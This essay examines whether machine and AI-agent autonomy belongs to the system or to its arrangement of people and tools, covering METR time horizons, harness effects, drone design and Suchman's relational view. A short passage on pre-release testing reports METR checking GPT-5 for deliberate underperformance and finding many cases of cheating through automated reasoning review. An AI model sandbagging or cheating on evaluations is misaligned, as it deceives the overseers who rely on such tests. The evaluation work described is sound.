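METR starts with a set of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a version with 228 tasks and typically about four human attempts at each. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the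 successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure.

Next the testers put the model in a harness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they use a small practice set of tasks to choose the harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text, and check suspicious runs for cheating.

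The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success, METR's original formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means more success at every length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Take an invented model with α = 4 and β = 0.5, and measure t in minutes:

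| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---:|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 74% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |

The 50 per cent horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes. Anyone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five should use the 80 per cent horizon, which is only about 37 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. METR warns against confusing the two, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does an agent have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

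Time horizons have doubled every seven months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress remains fast and is getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

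The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Neither problem is serious if the aim is only to rank models, because shifting or stretching the scale does not change their order.

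### Testing before release

AI companies use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what precautions they will take as models improve. A company can't examine harnesses that its customers haven't built yet, or recall weights that other people have copied. So it makes sense to test, before release, what the model can do with good tools and no supervision, since somebody may eventually run it that way.

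METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, to assess whether it or its near successors might pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Unlike someone testing a material such as glass, METR also had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the testers judge this unlikely and detected many cases of cheating.

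Some thresholds in these frameworks depend on more than the model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's, which the company meets when two conditions hold. It must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause. The same model might not have that effect in a company with different staff and fewer computers.

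### The conditions of the test

METR's test is itself an arrangement. METR picks the harness, limits the run, rules out help and chooses tasks that a newcomer could do from written instructions. In the notation of the three claims, a time horizon measures something like

A(system, no helpers, METR's computers, METR's tasks),

which is not A(system). A critic can say that METR has not isolated anything intrinsic, and has only taken one unusual deployment as the standard.

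Defenders reply that people measure every disposition under standard conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 95 °C in Denver, but people still treat boiling point as a property of the liquid. Ethanol boils at a lower temperature than water in both places, so a chemist who ranks the two liquids by boiling point in one place can rely on that ranking in the other.

The reply succeeds only if agents behave like the liquids. For most pairs of systems s₁ and s₂, and any two arrangements r and r′ that people might realistically use,

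if A(s₁, r) > A(s₂, r), then A(s₁, r′) > A(s₂, r′).

A few exceptions among closely matched systems would not weaken the case. But if the order of the systems changed regularly from one arrangement to another, a test in one would be little guide to the next, and the choice of a standard would be arbitrary.

Researchers have tested this most directly by changing the harness, and large differences between models tend to remain. In the scores that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2 to 77.6. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

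Scores can fall steeply without changing the order of the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 68 to 34 per cent when a general-purpose harness replaced one built for coding. GPT-5 dropped from 46 to 12 per cent, so Sonnet stayed 22 points ahead. The paper rightly presents these figures as a warning, because anyone who compared Sonnet in the general harness with GPT-5 in the coding one would get the order wrong. But the figures also fit the boiling-point reply rather well, since Sonnet led when both models used the same harness.

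Other results fit it badly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests them on websites. The low figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577, but that whole range is below the range for CORE-Bench Hard. In a much smaller test of 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four harnesses, while GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one and came last in another. Several of these rankings depended on a difference of one task, so they may be mostly due to chance.

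The case for placing autonomy in the system would be stronger if better models were less sensitive to their harnesses, as the Claude scores suggest they are. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) preregistered that prediction, tested it on five models and rejected it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a more structured harness, and its accuracy varied by as much as 28 points. Training may be part of the reason. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5 per cent better in Anthropic's harness than in the benchmark's, and suggests that the model and Anthropic's tools had been optimised for each other.

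A defender can explain these results by counting the harness as part of the system, so that changing the harness produces a different system and a different score is no surprise. But the most worrying part of the packed-glass argument was that copying the weights copies the whole capacity, and that would no longer be true. The defender would probably do better to keep the claim about weights and limit it to large differences between models, where the evidence is good.

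Workplaces also differ from test suites in their people and tasks, and models perform much worse there than their horizons might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success. Estimates derived from general capability scores and METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A drop that affected every model equally would not change their ranking. The system-property view would be weakened if the drop were much larger for one model than for another with the same test score, which researchers could check in records of agents in use.

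## The engineering case that autonomy depends on the task and the team

Many people who build military drones and rescue robots concluded from practical problems that autonomy depends on the task and the team. Armed forces bought unmanned vehicles hoping to need fewer people, then had to find more people to run them. Engineers who studied the problem often blamed the habit of treating autonomy as a property of the vehicle that can be expressed as a level.

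### The Defense Science Board's complaint

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is an influential statement of this view. The Board independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force on autonomy wanted the armed forces to make more use of automated functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. But after reviewing many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense, the task force recommended abandoning all such work.

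The task force's main objection was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. A project team that has to reach a certain level by a deadline will add functions to the vehicle. It has less reason to spend money on a display that shows the operator what the vehicle is doing, even though operators won't trust a vehicle whose actions they can't follow.

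A single level also can't describe a vehicle whose autonomy varies within a mission. Suppose a drone holds its own altitude while a pilot picks the route and an analyst searches the video for trucks. The drone is at several levels at once, and the mixture changes when the pilot takes over for the landing. The task force therefore urged designers to stop treating autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation". It preferred to call autonomy a capability that helps the larger system of people and machines accomplish a mission.

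### Three views of a mission

In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers look at a system in three ways.

The *cognitive echelon* view covers everyone who uses the system, including the pilot, the sensor operator, the team leader who plans for several vehicles, and the mission commander. For each job, the designer asks what a person does and what a computer does. Small drones at the time often took two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The task force thought existing software could let one part-time operator handle several drones by telling each one what to look for and where.

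The *mission timeline* view follows the work from preparation and take-off, through the main part of the flight, to landing. Most of the automation the task force saw was for the uneventful middle, when a drone flies between points on a map. The task force saw unused opportunities for automation at the start and end of the mission, and in mid-flight when the plan no longer fits the situation.

The *trade-off* view is about what a new automatic function may cost elsewhere. The task force listed five balances that a designer can upset:

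| What the designer has to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Doing expected missions very well, and coping with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still fits | The system persists with the wrong plan |
| Central control, and control spread among units | Coordination takes more people |
| A close view, and a wide one | People have too much data and decide more slowly |
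| Short-term goals, and long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

Drone patrols could require many support staff. Planners had expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85, around the clock. It became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The extra data from the Predator drone required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of that data reached soldiers on foot.

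Designers can use the three views as a checklist, but not to determine whether one drone is more autonomous than another. The task force thought that arguing about definitions of autonomy had wasted time and money.

### Order, context and components

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their paper on the "seven deadly myths" partly in response to the Board's report, and they agree with nearly all of it. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because David Woods, one of the four authors, is also listed as a panel member in the Defense Science Board's briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012).

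One of their objections is that the levels have no consistent order. Three of the four had already argued this at more length in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The ten-level scale of 1978 ranks a computer that finds the options below one that chooses among them. But if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn of them, it is not obvious whether the person or the computer has more power. For example, if a booking program shows a traveller three flights out of 200, she makes the choice but never learns about the other 197.

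A machine can also rank differently depending on which part of autonomy one considers. A computer at level 6 sits near the middle of the scale because it acts unless a person stops it. It can do all of the work, so it is fully self-sufficient, but it has very little self-directedness because a person directs it throughout.

The argument from context uses the example of the Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some cars could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were "semi-autonomous" when judged on the whole course but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is "a relationship between the machine and a task in a given situation".

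This is a good argument against saying "fully autonomous" without naming a task. It is weaker as an argument that autonomy does not belong to the car. Let T(m) be the set of tasks and settings that machine m can manage without help. If car *a* can only follow empty roads, and car *b* can do that and handle traffic as well, then

T(a) ⊂ T(b),

and redefining the task doesn't change either set. It only changes which member of the set people are talking about. Car *b* is more self-sufficient than car *a* by any reasonable standard. The order would fail only for a pair of cars that could each do something the other couldn't, and even then each car would still have its own set.

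Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that autonomy is a "widget", a discrete component that an engineer can add to a vehicle. They stress how much any performer relies on its surroundings. A household thermostat isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, but he depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. These examples show that nobody and nothing is autonomous at everything, but autonomy can still be a property of the system, just as strength is a property of a weightlifter who can't lift everything.

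### Freedom and competence on two axes

The positive proposal in the "myths" paper is a diagram with self-sufficiency along one axis and self-directedness up the other. Its four corners are:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine in the "burden" corner can do little, and people have to direct everything it does. Designers would like to move it diagonally upwards, giving it more freedom as it becomes more competent. The early Mars rovers were in the under-reliance corner, and a weekend agent that can't recognise a forged invoice is in the over-trust corner.

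Even in the top right corner, where the machine is competent and free, the people around it may not know what it is doing or why. Suppose the small firm's weekend agent becomes very good at spotting forged invoices and holds back a payment that looks wrong. On Monday the supplier calls to complain, and nobody in the office can explain what happened. Bradshaw and colleagues would count this as a failure of the team even if the agent was right about the invoice.

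A point on the diagram describes a machine in a particular job. The firm could move its agent down the page by requiring approval for each payment, and to the left by giving it contracts to negotiate. The diagram thus shows autonomy depending on the task and the team. It also assumes that there is a fact about the machine's competence. A firm over-trusts its agent when it gives the agent more freedom than the agent can handle, which makes sense only if what the agent can handle is distinct from what the firm allows.

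### Coactive design

Engineers need a method for thinking about the team, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) provide one in *Coactive Design*. Several of them developed it at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida.

The designer first breaks the task into small parts and lists the *capacities* each part requires, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do it alone. The designer then rates each possible performer, human or machine, on every part. Green means the performer can do it, yellow that it can but not with complete reliability, orange that it can contribute but needs help, and red that it cannot do it at all.

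The designer then rates everyone else's help as impossible (red), necessary (orange), useful for reliability (yellow) or useful for speed (green). Dependence is *hard* when the performer needs the help, and *soft* when the performer could manage alone but would do better with it. A scale that only records who does what would miss soft dependence, and Johnson and colleagues think that handling it well often separates great teams from good ones.

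Finally, the designer chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what each party must be able to do:

- *observe*: see the relevant facts about the other party, the task and the surroundings;
- *predict*: know what the other party will do well enough to plan around it;
- *direct*: influence what the other party does, by a command, a correction or a warning.

One of their examples is a robot that drives around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could safely drive through one. A person can usually tell from a picture, so the robot must ask when it is unsure (predict), send the picture (observe) and act on the answer (direct). In the roboticist Terrence Fong's original system, the robot decided for itself if no answer came in time, so its dependence on the person was soft.

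### Opening a door

Suppose a humanoid robot has to open a door with a lever handle, and its operator is in another building. A simplified chart might look like this:

| Part of the task | Robot alone | What the operator can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Often misjudges its position | Recognises it and corrects the position | A clear view, and a virtual handle to drag into place |
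| Walk to the door | Keeps its balance, but may stop in a bad spot | Chooses a better spot, but reacts too late to help with balance | A preview of where the robot will stand, and a way to move that spot |
| Turn the lever | Sometimes fails | Adjusts the grip and tries again | A preview of the arm's movement, and controls to change it |
| Check that the latch is open | Cannot tell | Can tell by looking | A view of the door, and a way to stop or repeat the action |

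Most of the last column concerns the screen and controls in the other building. A better arm would improve the third row but not the fourth, where the robot would still push against a latched door if the operator couldn't see it.

IHMC's engineers met much the same problem when they taught a real robot, Nadia, to go through a push door (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*). Nadia located the handle from a printed marker, often poorly, and the camera picture was not good enough for the operator to correct the measurement without looking at the door directly. When a grip failed, the operator could also walk over and push on the robot's hand to feel the forces. An operator in another building could not have done either of these things. With that help, building the sequence of movements took 33 minutes,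 and Nadia then went through the door in 35 seconds without intervention.

The robots have since taken over more of the work. The system in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to find handles without a marker. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026), all of the sensing and control is on board a newer robot, Alex. The operator can pause Alex, go through its actions one at a time or edit them while it runs. If the connection degrades, Alex still has what it needs to finish the task or stop in a controlled way. An expert still builds each new behaviour, which took just under two hours of active work for one new type of door, but people are much less necessary while the robot is opening the door.

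The best evidence that coactive design works comes from DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose. IHMC's engineers first recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it. The replay kept failing, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script didn't let the operator check it either. The engineers then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. Over five runs of the hose task the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

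IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. One competition can't show how much of the lead came from the method, since the teams also differed in their software and operators. IHMC had worked hard on its walking program, for example, but walking can't explain the whole lead because its robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times.

### What stays with the machine

These arguments and cases establish that autonomy depends on the task and the team. The same robot could succeed or fail at the same door depending on whether the operator was in the room. The cases don't show how common such effects are, because engineers chose them to illustrate a point.

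They don't support the constitutive claim, and the engineers' work counts somewhat against it. Johnson and colleagues define capacity as a set of things "inherent" to whoever performs the task, although they add that the interaction between a robot and its environment determines every aspect of its capacity. Their definition comes close to treating a machine's profile across settings as a property of the machine. Alex's ability to carry on without its operator is a capacity of this kind, and Alex has it even on days when the connection never fails. The Defense Science Board also recommended developing autonomy software separately from vehicles, so that the armed forces could upgrade the software without buying new vehicles. Software that can move between vehicles is fairly close to a widget.

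### Levels as a partial description

In 2018 the human-factors researcher David Kaber opened an exchange about levels of automation in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with an article on the assumptions behind them. Mica Endsley, who had worked on such scales, defended them in reply. She argued that the level of automation is one of the central design decisions, along with how finely a person can control the machine, whether the division of work changes over time, and what the interface shows. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued against using levels and proposed analysing interdependence instead.

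Endsley's defence seems right, within limits. A hospital can use a level to state quickly how much say a nurse has over an insulin pump. The level doesn't show whether she can see why the software chose the dose, but it is still the first thing to ask for.

The two sides are also closer in practice than the exchange suggests. The colours in a coactive design chart form a four-level scale from "cannot do it" to "can do it all". The chart avoids most of the objections to levels because designers rate each part of the task separately and put the helper's rating beside the performer's. But it takes far more work to produce than a single number, and it applies only to one task and one team. Johnson and colleagues accept that designers have to keep revising it as the machine changes.

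## Suchman's case that autonomy exists only in arrangements of people and machines

The engineers who argued against levels of automation still treated people and machines as two separate sides and asked how they should work together. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studies how people come to draw the line between the two. She concludes that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines, and that neither has it alone. Her conclusion goes beyond the engineers' dependence claim towards the constitutive claim that there is no fact about a machine's autonomy apart from such an arrangement.

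### Plans and photocopiers

Suchman began with a theory of human action. In the early 1980s, cognitive scientists commonly held that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, and engineers designed computer systems on the same model. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a doctoral thesis that became a book in 1987, argues that people use plans as resources while acting, but that plans do not determine what they do. Suchman borrows a contrast between two navigators. A European navigator charts a course, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman holds that all action is like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully someone has planned it. A plan resembles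 a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. She calls action that responds to its circumstances *situated action*.

Suchman studied a large photocopier. Xerox had advertised that users only had to press a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman persuaded her colleagues to install one at the research centre, and filmed scientists and engineers having trouble with it too. Other researchers there built a computerised adviser that guided users according to a plan of the copying job. Suchman explains in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that the adviser could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, so it missed users' puzzled looks. Users had to work out for themselves how its instructions applied to the copier.

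### Where the machine ends

The 2007 book reprints the earlier one with new chapters. Suchman now asks how people and things together produce "the effect of machines-as-agents", and sets aside whether machines are really agents.

In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Suchman described in her thesis, students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students still found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. Suchman thinks this helps to explain why people found DOCTOR, an early chatbot, intelligent.

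Suchman calls an arrangement of people and things a *configuration*. In computing, to configure a system is to set up its parts and the connections between them. Suchman adds a second sense, from the word "figure", in which a configuration also includes a picture of what the human is and what the machine is. This picture determines whose work people notice. If it includes only the small firm's weekend agent, the agent appears to pay the bills alone. A wider picture also includes the owner who wrote the standing instructions, the suppliers who answer queries, and the staff who keep the bank and the mail server running.

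Suchman, in *Agencies in Technology Design*, gives an example from keyhole surgery. The surgeon works from a camera image instead of looking into a large incision, so somebody has to keep the cameras, monitors and instruments working together. Much of this falls to nurses, who are noticed less even as their work becomes more central to the operation. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024) similarly says that automation in general relies on unseen contributions from users, service workers and facilitators.

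Suchman holds that every boundary is a "cut" that somebody makes, so the widest boundary is not necessarily the true one. In her view, whoever makes the cut has some responsibility for what it leaves out.

### The debt to Barad

The idea of a cut comes from Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist who became a feminist philosopher. Suchman summarises Barad's view in a talk published as *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (Suchman, 2016), saying that individuals are effects of their relations. This reverses the usual assumption that two things exist first and then interact.

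Barad develops this from the physicist Niels Bohr, who held that an observed object and the equipment that observes it form a single whole. Bohr gave the example of a person feeling her way across a dark room with a stick. If she grips the stick firmly, she feels the floor through it and it becomes part of the observer, but if she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself and it becomes the thing observed. For Barad, observer and object become separate only within a particular arrangement. Suchman applies this to computers, arguing that "person" and "machine" become separate things through divisions that people make in practice. She quotes Barad's summary that agency "is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world".

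Suchman and Thimm (2024) published an interview whose title states the position that no machine "acts outside of relations with humans". This is compatible with both relational claims. Somebody built, powers or uses every machine, so almost anyone could accept the title as a statement of dependence. But a machine could depend on people in this way and still have autonomy of its own, just as a person's height is a fact about her even though she would not exist without her mother.

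### Why Weber and Suchman write about weapons

Jutta Weber, a scholar of science and technology at the University of Paderborn, and Suchman make the full case in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), with weapons as their example. They start from the law of war, which allows killing only if the attacker can distinguish combatants from civilians, and which requires a human to answer for the killing. Both requirements make it important to know what the people did and what the machine did.

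Weber and Suchman then trace where the idea of an autonomous machine came from. Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener and others developed in the 1940s, studied how animals and machines steer themselves by feedback. Behaviour-based robotics, which dates from the 1980s, builds robots that respond fairly directly to what they sense without first working out a complete plan. Weber and Suchman credit both fields with challenging the Enlightenment picture of a self-contained individual who thinks and then acts. In a feedback system, for example, behaviour comes from a loop between the device and its surroundings. But they argue that researchers in both fields returned to parts of the old picture when they set out to build intelligent, autonomous machines.

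Weber and Suchman then closely read a Pentagon plan for unmanned systems up to 2038. The plan describes progress from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones that make decisions without human interaction. This description presents autonomy as a stage in the machine's own development. Weber and Suchman want readers to see it instead as the result of practices that people could change.

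According to *Crossing the line*, a Geographical Imaginations post that quotes the chapter's outline, Weber and Suchman draw on feminist studies of science to treat autonomy as an effect of how people join humans to machines or separate them, rather than as an attribute "inherent in entities". On this view, autonomy and responsibility always arise within a particular configuration of humans and machines. Weber and Suchman still want the law to mark out human responsibility, while recognising that human and machine action in war are inseparable.

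The same post quotes a *New York Times* report of a missile test that shows why the boundary matters. A bomber launched an experimental missile off southern California, and the pilots directed it at first. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut communication, chose one of three ships and struck an unmanned freighter. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous because people were sufficiently involved in its targeting. The physicist Mark Gubrud called it "artificial intelligence outside human control". They don't seem to disagree about what happened during the flight. The Pentagon includes the people who prepared and launched the missile, while Gubrud concentrates on the flight after communication ended.

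Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the question of human control further, from military operations to democratic governance.

### The argument in steps

Put in numbered steps, the argument in these works runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a machine does, it does with the support of people, infrastructure and rules.
2. When these change, the machine's ability or freedom to act without people often changes too.
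3. So how autonomous a machine is depends on its arrangement.
4. Nobody can say whether a machine acts "without help" until they have said what belongs to the machine and what is outside it.
5. Nothing in the machine settles this. People draw the boundary when they design, test, sell and describe it.
6. So apart from an arrangement in which people have drawn the boundary, there is no fact about how autonomous the machine is.

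Most of the engineers would accept the argument up to step 3, the dependence claim. At step 5 the argument moves from that claim to the constitutive claim, which is step 6.

Step 4 seems right. Software engineers who disagree about whether a harness is part of an agent will also disagree about how much help the agent had. Step 5 is at least partly right, for the same reason. But step 6 doesn't follow. London has about 8,600 residents if "London" means the old City and about 8.8 million if it means Greater London. People drew both boundaries and neither is the natural one, but once someone has picked a boundary, the number of people living inside it is a fact. In the same way, once a tester has defined the system as these weights, this harness and this computer, it is a matter of fact which tasks it can finish unaided in a given setting. Steps 4 and 5 show that a statement about autonomy has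 to specify a boundary, which is a useful rule but much weaker than step 6.

Barad's philosophy would fill the gap in Suchman's argument. If a machine doesn't exist as a separate thing before its relations, it can't have autonomy as a property of its own. But this premise applies to everything, so it would make a car's weight an effect of relations too. It therefore can't show that autonomy is relational in a way that weight isn't.

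### Would human autonomy disappear too?

People depend on such arrangements as much as machines do. Suchman cites Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia, in which the work of keeping a patient alive passes step by step from the patient's body to staff and machines, and then back. If this kind of dependence means that a machine has no autonomy of its own, the same should be true of the patient and of a soldier.

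Many relational writers accept this. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Thomas Christian Bächle writes that external factors constitute autonomy for humans and machines alike. People need language, laws and bodies to be autonomous. He doesn't conclude that nobody is autonomous, and he doesn't have to, because arrangements can differ in how much freedom they give a person.

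Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, illustrate this with a case composed from research on therapy for children. Noah learns to wash his hands carefully during the pandemic, and within two years the habit becomes a compulsion. Three years later, his therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises. He can then use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge to wash. Kropp and Renner call the result *co-agency*, because Noah, the wristband and the therapists produce it jointly. The wristband makes him more dependent on a device, but if it works, he will have more control over what he does.

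So the relational view can keep human autonomy, but it is harder to see how it supports Suchman's case against autonomous weapons, which depends on a difference between people and machines. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a paper for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, argues that nobody can turn the legal idea of a civilian into code. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant, and leaves soldiers to judge who that is. According to Suchman, soldiers can apply such a rule because people can judge how it fits a situation, whereas a machine's designers must specify the conditions exactly. She concludes that autonomous weapons should be illegal. Near the end, she adds that autonomy is "not an individual capacity" of a human or a machine, and that configurations of people and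 technologies make it possible.

The main argument of the Geneva paper doesn't need this last remark and is hard to reconcile with it, because the argument compares what a soldier can do with what a machine can do, which assumes that each brings some capacity to the battlefield. One of its premises is also less plausible now that language models act on loosely worded instructions, such as "pay the usual suppliers", without anyone specifying the conditions for each payment. Suchman expected machine learning to leave the problem unsolved, since learning systems still needed data in specified formats. Her doubt about whether a weapon could reliably recognise a civilian may still be justified, but it concerns the weapon's capability.

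Weber and Suchman also treat people differently because a court can call a person to account. This reason doesn't depend on the soldier having better judgement than the machine, but it does require somebody to be in control. Hälterlein and Weber cast doubt on that control in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, where they argue that feminist studies of science have refuted the idea that meaningful human control can secure human autonomy over such weapons. Suchman's Geneva paper uses meaningful human control as its test of which weapons to prohibit, so the relational view can evidently count against her proposal.

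### Can a capacity be real if it depends on conditions?

Defenders of the system-property view will say that a system can have a capacity even if it needs the right conditions to exercise it. A pianist can't play without a piano, but she keeps her training when she moves from one hall to another.

Suchman can reply that she never called the capacity unreal. In the Geneva paper she says that different configurations make different capacities possible, so her disagreement is over what the capacity belongs to. She also argues against relying on capacities measured in isolation. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas criticised a planned American missile defence by asking separately whether its software carried out its specification and whether the specification fitted the conditions the software would meet. Suchman argues that simulated tests can answer the first question but never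 the second. To answer the second, engineers need repeated trials under realistic conditions or experience of the system in use, and they can't get either for a complex weapon with deadly effects.

This is a good reason to distrust a test score as a forecast. But it shows only that the machine's capacity may be hard to discover, not that the machine has none. Kropp and Renner's own case also gives some support to the pianist's side. They want the wristband to help Noah until he no longer needs it. If the therapy works, he will leave with a new ability that he can use at school, at home and in arrangements that nobody has planned.

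The constitutive claim is more convincing for self-directedness than for self-sufficiency, because self-directedness means freedom from someone's control. The small firm allows its agent to pay invoices and could forbid it tomorrow. A copy of the same weights on an unused disk is neither permitted nor forbidden to do anything, so it has no degree of self-directedness until someone puts it to use. This argument doesn't depend on Barad, only on what "self-directedness" means. Self-sufficiency is different, because the unused copy keeps the abilities it gained in training.

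### What changes when the machine improves?

The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) cites a United Nations report that Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data connection to their operator. Suppose an army replaces a drone that needs this connection with one that doesn't, and keeps the same commander, crew and orders. When the enemy jams the connection, the old drone becomes useless and the new one keeps working. If every action belongs to the whole arrangement, it is hard to say what the army has gained beyond a different arrangement.

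One relational reply is that the rest of the arrangement never stays the same for long. In the study of keyhole surgery that Suchman uses, each change to the equipment made further changes necessary. The small firm might have a similar experience if it gave its weekend agent a better model and then rewrote the agent's instructions to suit. With invented figures:

| Invoices handled without help, out of 100 | Old model | New model |
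|---|---:|---:|
| Old instructions | 60 | 80 |
| New instructions | 65 | 95 |

The firm goes from 60 to 95, a gain of 35. If it changes the model first, the model adds 20 and the instructions add 15. If it changes the instructions first, they add only 5 and the model adds 30. So there is no single answer to how much of the gain is due to the model, and anyone who credits the machine with all 35 leaves out the person who rewrote the instructions. These figures fit the dependence claim, but the two models can still be compared, because the new one does better with both sets of instructions.

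A relational writer could also say that the new model is more *capable*, and keep the word "autonomous" for what happens in the arrangement. This reply is consistent and probably the best one, but it greatly narrows the dispute with the system-property view. Both sides would then agree that machines keep their abilities when they move from one place to another, and would differ mainly over what to call those abilities.

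Relational writers don't always keep to that usage, though. Kropp and Renner deny that agency is an inherent property of isolated entities, but they also say that people and technical agents "possess varying degrees of autonomy". They contrast a blood pressure monitor, which is passive, with a pacemaker, which intervenes autonomously. They also say that a wristband that learns to adjust its own thresholds gains a degree of autonomous decision-making that one with fixed thresholds lacks, even though the boy and his therapists may be the same. Elsewhere they write that technology cannot change itself, which is hard to reconcile with the wristband that learns. Bächle says that autonomy is not a property, but then calls the humanoid robot with social features the most autonomous artificial agent there is. He argues that such a robot can form more relations with its surroundings, but it can do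 so because of its arms, legs, face and sensors.

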